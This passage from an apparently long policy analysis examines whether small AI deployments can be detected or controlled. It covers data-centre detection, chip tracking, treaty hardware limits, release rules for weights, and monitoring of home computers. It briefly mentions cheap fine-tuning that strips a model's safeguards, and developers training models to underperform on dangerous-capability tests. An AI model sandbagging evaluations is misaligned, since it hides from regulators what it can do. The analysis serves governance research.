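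Four misses are very little evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis, which they think shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but not that smaller sites escape. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

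The argument from cooling equipment is stronger because it doesn't depend on Clymer's sample. Cooling towers become uneconomic below about the size where the program stopped working, so even a better program would have no towers to recognise at smaller sites. It might still pick up weaker clues, such as how many chillers a building has for its size. That could lower the limit to about a megawatt, but it is hard to see what clue would remain at 100 kilowatts.

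### Too many buildings to check

Even a fairly good clue is of little use if millions of ordinary buildings share it. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of them would produce 59,000 false alarms. Central chillers, the clue to a 1-megawatt site, are found in 3 per cent of the buildings, or about 180,000. Packaged air conditioning, the clue to a 100-kilowatt site, is found in about 2.5 million.

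There are far fewer known data centres. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 per cent confidence in each range, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. For the largest sites, they added up the numbers that technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total electricity use. They expected to have missed many data centres in China and many small ones that companies run for themselves. The building boom since 2023 has added more large sites.

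Four inspection teams, each visiting one data centre a day, could cover 1,325 data centres in a year. Covering 30,000 would take more than 80 teams, and most of their visits would be wasted. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some of the buildings run classified government networks, whose owners would not welcome foreign inspectors. Inspectors would also miss a secret site in a rented workshop, because it would not be on their list of data centres.

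A steady 10-megawatt load stands out in an electricity supplier's records, but the records don't show what the customer is doing. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Similar customers at 1 megawatt include telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, and at 100 kilowatts there are millions.

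China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining shows that regional electricity totals reveal little about small loads. After banning cryptocurrency transactions, the government asked local officials to investigate abnormal power use (Fortune, 2021). Miners in Jiangsu used about 0.01 per cent of the province's electricity. The province consumed roughly 640 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, so its miners together averaged about 7 megawatts. Officials could find a load that small only by looking at individual customers or neighbourhoods.

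### Tracing chips to their owners

Investigators can also start by tracing who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tallies the owners of the world's leading AI chips, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. These figures are in H100-equivalents, since Epoch credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world's total. The number of physical chips is different because one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

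Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips have ordinary explanations. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "Other" owners. It thinks the most important of these other owners are probably smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of data centres. The category also includes national research laboratories and firms that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

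A bound that high doesn't help find a small group. A hundred H100s are one part in 200,000 of the total, and 16 are less than one part in a million. Epoch's estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference would fill 14,000 containers of 100 H100s each.

The tally also records who owns chips, not who uses them. If a group rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's. The tally doesn't track which country the chips are in, and its main figures leave out smuggled ones. The numbers, which describe the end of 2025, also go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, according to Epoch AI.

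Epoch has located a much smaller share of this hardware than it has traced to owners. In November 2025, its map of data centres covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, 404 Media reported. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites. Epoch warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many smaller ones (under 100 megawatts) could add up to a significant amount. A 100-megawatt site uses a thousand times as much power as the container.

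### What led police to illegal mines

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are a useful comparison because they are also rooms full of computers that run day and night. The German broadcaster DW reports that Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, detected 13,827 premises mining with stolen power between 2020 and August 2025. Covert Access Team, in *Illegal Crypto Mining & The Grid*, puts the losses at $1.11 billion, an average of about $80,000 per site. At roughly 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour, $80,000 would pay for nearly 900,000 kilowatt-hours, about what a 100-kilowatt container uses in a year. Many of the mines probably drew less power and ran for more than a year.

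Electricity companies find many sites of this size, but nobody knows what share they find, because the mines they miss aren't counted.

Trouble on the local grid exposed several of these mining sites. In Lampang, in northern Thailand, officials investigated because electrical cables at neighbouring buildings had overheated and begun to melt, according to Khaosod English's *Bitcoin mining raid uncovers major power theft* (2026). In Malaysia, New Straits Times (2024) describes a terrace house and a shophouse where miners had worked for six months. The authorities noticed that the area was using too much electricity, and nearby industries complained of low voltage. Sarawak Energy's *Unoccupied Muara Tuang Warehouse Operating as Cryptocurrency Mining Centre Found Stealing Electricity* (2021) reports that a complaint from a member of the public about an interrupted supply led the company to more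 than 180 machines. An unusually high load in an industrial area led the same company to another 55, according to DayakDaily's *Sarawak Energy, police bust cryptocurrency mining operator for electricity theft in Bintulu*.

In these cases, the load was large for the local wires. Tens of kilowatts can overload a cable sized for a row of shops, though they hardly matter to a national grid. A gaming PC uses less power than an electric kettle, which is too little to overload such a cable.

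Some of the mines that Sarawak Energy found were small. The company's *Cryptocurrency-Related Power Theft Uncovered In Pujut, Miri* (2025) describes one with 17 machines in a house, which used about 7,000 ringgit of electricity a month. Its *Another Case of Electricity Theft Linked to Cryptocurrency Mining Uncovered in Miri* (2025) describes one with 25 machines in a shophouse, which used about 18,000 ringgit a month. At around 0.30 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the loads were about 32 and 82 kilowatts. The smaller load is close to that of 16 H100s with their cooling.

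These miners were all stealing power, which made them easier for an electricity company to notice than 16 H100s run by a paying customer would be. A company can compare the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood with the total on the meters there. Theft shows up as a gap between the two, and the company has a financial reason to find the thief. A customer who pays causes no gap, and 32 kilowatts is a normal load for a small business.

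Cryptocurrency miners have a strong motive to steal electricity. It makes up more than 80 per cent of their cash operating costs, according to Cambridge research cited by Covert Access Team. For a group renting an eight-chip H100 server, the electricity is worth only about a ninth of the rent, so stealing it would save little.

AI hardware also costs far more per watt than mining hardware. The machines in the Sarawak warehouse were worth over 440,000 ringgit in total, or around $600 each. A million dollars would buy about 1,700 of them, which would draw several megawatts. The same money would buy two to four H100 servers, which would draw 20 to 40 kilowatts. An AI group would therefore use about a hundredth as much electricity as a mine with the same budget, and its purchases would be easier to notice than its electricity use.

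### The comparison with cannabis farms

Thirty 600-watt lamps in an indoor cannabis farm draw 18 kilowatts, nearly as much as two H100 servers. Police sometimes can't tell the two kinds of site apart from outside. In the West Midlands, officers searched a suspected cannabis farm and found about 100 cryptocurrency-mining computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Police Surprised Electricity Thieves Were Mining Crypto, not Growing Weed*. Before the search, they had been told that many people visited the unit during the day, and they had flown a drone over it. In Spain, police first suspected that some stables held a cannabis farm, but concluded after further inquiries that it was probably a cryptocurrency mine. Snopes' *Did a Police Drug Raid Unexpectedly Find a Bitcoin Farm Instead?* says they found more than 21 machines.

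An American cannabis case shows how police combine the evidence. Federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house and found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used this image, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that using such a camera on a home is a search, which normally requires a warrant. American police therefore generally can't scan a city for warm houses, even if the cameras are good enough.

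Cannabis farms are easier to find than AI sites in some ways. The plants smell, and growers have to deliver a bulky product to buyers, who may talk. An AI group can send its model's output over the internet and leave the machines running for weeks without a visit. It would probably attract fewer tips from neighbours than either growers or miners do.

### Informants and purchase records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could each verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The paper treats satellite and aerial images as only supplementary, because a determined state could get around them. The methods that depend on people can still work if developers spread their computing over many small sites, because the project as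 a whole involves just as many people.

The number of people matters a great deal. If each member of a group has the same independent chance p of talking in a given year, then for a group of n people:

chance that at least one talks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had a 1 per cent chance of talking, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them would. For a group of four, the chance would be 4 per cent, or just under 19 per cent if each member had a 5 per cent chance of talking. The members of a small group may also know and trust each other, which would lower the chance further.

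Baker and colleagues recognise this weakness and expect it to grow as AI takes over more of the engineering and projects need fewer people. Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not a group with two servers. But criminal groups often have suppliers, customers and former partners who know something and may want a reward or a lighter sentence. A rogue team inside a company has colleagues who might notice missing chip time.

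A tip also makes sensors more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten mention instruments that detect a site's vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions. These have to be close to the building, so investigators can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Two independent detection methods that each find 40 per cent of sites would together find 64 per cent.

Purchase records remain useful for finding small sites because buying even a single server leaves a record of the invoice, delivery and payment. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for buildings, partly because few factories can make advanced chips. They think a state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide a cluster of them, so the better time to catch it is when it acquires the chips. This applies even more to a group with 16 chips, which shows almost no physical signs but has spent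 several hundred thousand dollars on unusual equipment. Baker and colleagues add that data centres contain many other specialised parts, whose suppliers also keep records.

Smuggling shows that these records can miss many chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 in violation of American export controls. The estimate is very uncertain, but that many chips would be enough for over 6,000 clusters of 16. An invoice identifies the first buyer, but it may not show where the chips go if that buyer resells them.

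Purchase records are nearly useless for finding a gaming PC that runs a harmful model, because manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year and the buyer looks the same as someone who wants to play games. The machine needs no special wiring or cooling, and only one person has to know about it. An informant could still expose its owner. Otherwise, investigators would probably have to work backwards from the harm, for example by following the payments in a fraud. Baker and colleagues point out that the effects of a forbidden AI system may not be visible until it has already done damage.

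## What controls can still reach small systems

Even if nobody can find a small group's machines, rules could limit what the group can buy, what it can download and who can help it. Current laws do little of this. They apply to companies that train very large models and place no duties on people who later run a copy.

### Where the limits fall

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to follow a year later. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those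 with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan.

At the H100 rents used earlier, training a model at the European limit would cost about $37 million, and at the Californian limit about $370 million. No small group could afford either, and some of the models it might download were also trained with less compute than either limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and that of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. By the estimate given earlier, even GPT-5 would be below California's limit.

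Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that they want to use to halt progress towards superintelligence. Led by the United States and China, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Existing models could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. The treaty would also require any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Chips would count as one set if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same job.

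Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals with hardware limits, one from Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one from Anthony Aguirre. Their limits are in FLOP/s, and the table shows the equivalent number of H100s.

| Rule | Limit on training | Limit on hardware | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Extra duties above 10^26 FLOP | None | In force |
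| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Declaration above 16 H100s | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 | Proposal |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 | Proposal |

Only the hardware limits could affect a group that runs a finished model on its own machines, and most of the machines described earlier are below even the strictest limit, which is sixteen H100s. Together, sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which exceeds the total memory of six linked DGX Sparks or of a server with eight RTX PRO 6000s or eight H200s. Scher and colleagues define AI chips broadly enough to include gaming cards, but a group would need about forty of the largest ones in one place to reach the limit.

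The 16-chip rule would cover the servers that Qwen3.8-Max needs and the dozens or hundreds of chips that research like the HAWK attack might take. It would not cover the fraud and propaganda campaigns in Puri's study, a single agent attacking a poorly defended company, or a model answering one person's questions about biology.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Running efficiently, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, which makes it impractical to secretly train a model above the ban's threshold. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though the proposal allows the limit to be cut to eight if necessary.

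The limit would also have to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

Even above 16 chips, the treaty is mainly meant to stop the training of new models. Inspectors would check whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would usually be allowed. Scher and colleagues say that if a model capable of catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures. Their plan depends on stopping training before anyone produces such a model.

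### What a much lower limit would catch

Governments could try to cover small systems by lowering the limits to the amount of computation that a harmful campaign needs. Puri, who works at RAND, tested this idea by estimating how much computation five ordinary uses of AI need. The last row of the table gives a comparable figure for the Brexit propaganda campaign, calculated from the token count and model sizes in Puri's simulation.

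| Use | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Checking a day of email for fraud in a 1,000-person organisation | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1 million to 10 million |
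| Writing the posts for a campaign like the Brexit one | 10,000 to 600,000 |

Puri concludes that every legitimate use needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. The published numbers don't support this for the call centre or the email check, which both need much less than the propaganda campaign. The email figure also seems to contain an error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens get 10 million tokens in total, but Puri's calculation uses 800,000. Correcting this raises the email check to about 10,000 trillion operations, about the same as the smallest version of the campaign.

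A limit on computation low enough to stop the propaganda campaign would also apply to universities, carmakers, online shops and a great many people with a good graphics card. Training the recommendation system takes more computation than the whole campaign, and the protein research takes about as much or more. An H100 at peak speed could do all the arithmetic for the largest version of the campaign in ten minutes, and a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could do it in about two hours. The limit also wouldn't help inspectors tell a propagandist from other users, because they can't work out the purpose of a computation from its size.

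Export controls are also hard to apply to small systems. Puri notes that neither the V100 nor Apple's M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers, was under US export controls at the time of the study. Controlling such chips would disrupt trade with many harmless customers, and anyone who already owned one could keep using it.

### Tracking chips from the factory

A government that can't find chips in use may be able to follow them from the start, since very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and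 delivery to a monitored building.

In principle, tracking works for small quantities of chips as well as large ones, because each chip has its own record. If a factory refused to take part, the countries in the agreement could try to halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain feasible for some years, since a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today. They add that a small theft in transit is easier than a large one.

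Chips sold before tracking starts are much harder to control. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a small group needs at most a few dozen. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every set of more than 16 H100-equivalents within its borders and move it to a declared building. The country would then update its list of chips every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and count broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed they had been destroyed. Smaller sets could stay where they were. Countries would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of loose chips, but buyers would not have to register them.

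Chips sold before tracking began will become a smaller share of the world's stock. The stock tripled in 2025, and after another year of such growth, those chips would make up a third of it. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. This matters especially for a small group, which would need only a tiny fraction of the old stock.

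Monitoring equipment could make some old chips easier to supervise. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines, whereas security features inside the chip may require new chips. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop. They think adding these features to existing chips could take another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

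Baker and colleagues' scheme would not cover a small group even if every part of it worked, because they excluded smaller users to avoid intruding on them.

### Checking where chips are

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of checks under the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals sent by the chips.

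Such a signal can show roughly where a chip is because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real distance is probably shorter. This is often enough to show that a chip is in the country where its buyer said it would be, but it doesn't identify the building or show what the chip is doing.

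The industry has publicly disagreed about whether this can work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do it. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. Three companies that backed the bill in a letter to Congress develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

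The requirement now has a good chance of becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) confirmed on 9 December that the defence bill included language from the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

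*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. Rehman is not a lawyer, but quotes the wording at length. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law passed to require a security mechanism, and could choose regular inspections instead of location signals. Rehman mainly objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

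The wording applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips sold and used inside the United States. It also seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay with the same owner. A small group in a country that can freely buy American chips does not need to smuggle them, so its machines would pass every location check.

Location checks are better suited to stopping large-scale smuggling. According to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state media report that draws on NBC, American prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. That is about 5,000 times the price of sixteen H100s. Stopping such shipments would make it harder for a rival state to build a large data centre, but it would affect a small group mainly by making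 chips scarcer on the black market.

### Withholding model weights

Withholding a model's weights limits what every machine can run, including gaming PCs and chips sold years ago, because nobody can run a model without its weights. This only works for models whose weights haven't been released yet.

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 prohibits developers from publishing model weights. The EU Act gives open models lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, that is more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier example of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens used less than a millionth of that.

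The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not stop such small changes either. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that governments can't stop people from using the ones with public weights. Their cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent large improvements. The cap is about 50,000 times the compute used in the fine-tuning example, and removing a model's safeguards can take even less compute than that example.

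A release rule could depend on what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it. Puri describes tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, with closer review or restricted access for models that score too high. This would cover distilled models, which a limit on training computation can miss. The tests would need to include a version without safeguards, since that is what a malicious user would run. Puri warns that tests go out of date quickly, that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them, and that a regulator would need enough skilled staff to keep up.

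Restricting release disadvantages people who mean no harm. Researchers study open models in ways that a paid service doesn't allow, and hospitals and small companies can use them without sending private data to anyone. A rule that applied only to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability would preserve most of these benefits. It would also need good security at the companies that withheld their weights, because a stolen copy is as useful to a criminal as a published one.

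### Checks on the outside help that a crime needs

Many crimes need something that a computer can't supply, and the people who supply it can refuse. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Banks can delay an unusual transfer and phone the account holder. Social networks can look for thousands of new accounts that behave alike. Puri recommends finding and protecting the materials and data that each kind of attack depends on.

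These checks work the same way whether the criminal uses a data centre, a gaming PC or no AI at all. They also work against models that people have already downloaded. That makes them more useful against a small group than any rule about chips.

They also change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Earlier, a group with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt had a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose that each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the group and ending its activities. The chance that it ever succeeds is then

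chance of success ÷ (chance of success + chance of exposure)

which is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent, however many attempts it can afford. Doubling the number of computers would make the group succeed or fail sooner, but would not improve its odds. This assumes that a failed attempt can lead back to the group, which is more realistic for an order of biological material than for an email from a stolen account.

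Some harms can be checked at only a few points. Someone can make a fake nude image of a classmate on a PC at home, and the first outsider able to stop it may be the operator of the website where the image appears. An attack on a badly protected network may need only an internet connection. In biology, the checks are only as strong as the least careful supplier, so countries would have to agree on common standards. Puri adds that this kind of protection needs money and cooperation between largely unrelated industries.

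Marking AI-generated text, images and speech so that software can recognise them helps less against a small group. The main AI companies can mark what their services produce, but a person who runs a model privately has no reason to do so. Filters have particular trouble with fraud because, as Puri notes, the script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like the script for an honest sales call.

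### Whether larger systems can defend against small ones

Some researchers think small systems will be manageable because larger ones will always be better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the theory behind this view. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to train a system with a given ability, but those who could already afford it can train a more capable one. If a company has a thousand times a group's budget and training becomes three times as efficient for both, the company can still do a thousand times as much training as the group.

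If budgets stay the same, the group's delay is

years behind = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If the company's budget is a thousand times the group's, and the cost of training a given model falls to a third each year, the group can train that model about 6.3 years after the company. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that this head start gives the largest investors time to test for dangerous abilities and warn others, and governments time to prepare defences.

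Groups that download open-weight models may be only months behind the company. But the company still has a better model and can run far more copies of it, which helps when searching software for flaws or examining millions of bank transfers.

Steven Byrnes, who thinks a gaming PC could eventually run human-level AI, argues that some harms depend on how capable the attacker's system is, even if someone else has a better one. If an attacker uses AI to design a dangerous virus, the virus is just as infectious even if a company has a more capable model. He also argues that defenders may not act, because the owner of a powerful system might see a threat but have no legal right to intervene, or be unwilling to pay to protect strangers.

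Both objections have support from people who study the problem in other ways. Puri cites surveys that found organisations struggling to deal with AI threats, often because they lack money, skilled staff or any obligation to act. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be much easier to attack with than to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They think defenders might eventually be able to secure all important computer systems, but that capable attackers will probably arrive before then.

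That period of danger is easy to estimate roughly:

time exposed = time defenders need − time before small groups get the ability

The lag of open-weight models and the time defenders need are both counted from when a leading company first has the ability. Open-weight models are about six or seven months behind in hacking, so a hospital that takes a year to replace vulnerable software is exposed for five or six months. A bank that finishes in three months is never exposed to a small group with an open model, though a thief who stole the company's weights could attack sooner. This calculation also assumes that the company tells defenders immediately. If it keeps the ability secret for six months, the hospital starts six months late.

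The hopeful view is therefore strongest for computer security at well-run organisations. Their defenders can use the better models directly, and one repair to widely used software can protect millions of machines. The view is weakest for biology, because making and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than designing one. Fraud is in between, because banks have good reasons to invest in detection but many victims are individuals with no security staff.

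Lennart Heim, a leading advocate of regulating AI through its hardware, has said that controls on computing gain time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a control that leaves a group with a tenth of the computation it would otherwise have delays it by about two years, and one that leaves it with a hundredth delays it by about four. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the idea that chip controls can keep an ability out of reach for good. The delay could be long enough to replace a hospital's software or set up DNA screening in most countries, if someone does the work.

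### The case against monitoring ordinary computers

If the other controls left a serious gap, a government might consider monitoring home computers directly. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty is the strictest in the table, oppose this. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

False alarms would be a serious problem for software that monitored home computers. Suppose it ran on 100 million of them and caught all 100 owners who were running a harmful model. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other owners, police would have to investigate about 100,000 innocent people to find the 100 guilty ones.

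The software would also need to determine how each model was being used, since the same model can write a fraudulent email or help someone answer a letter from the bank. It would have to read people's private messages, medical questions and unfinished work. A government could use the same access to look for its critics, and a hacker who broke into the system could reach every computer on it. Baker and colleagues warn that even inspecting large data centres could expose secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Such safeguards seem much less likely to work for 100 million homes than for a few hundred data centres.

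Police can still investigate a particular person when they have evidence, as they do with other computer crimes. The objection is to searching everyone to find a few people. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict AI research now than have to decide later whether to search everyone, because they expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually if training methods keep improving. People who consider a ban on research worse than the danger have to rely more on withholding the riskiest weights and on defences that don't depend on finding the machine.
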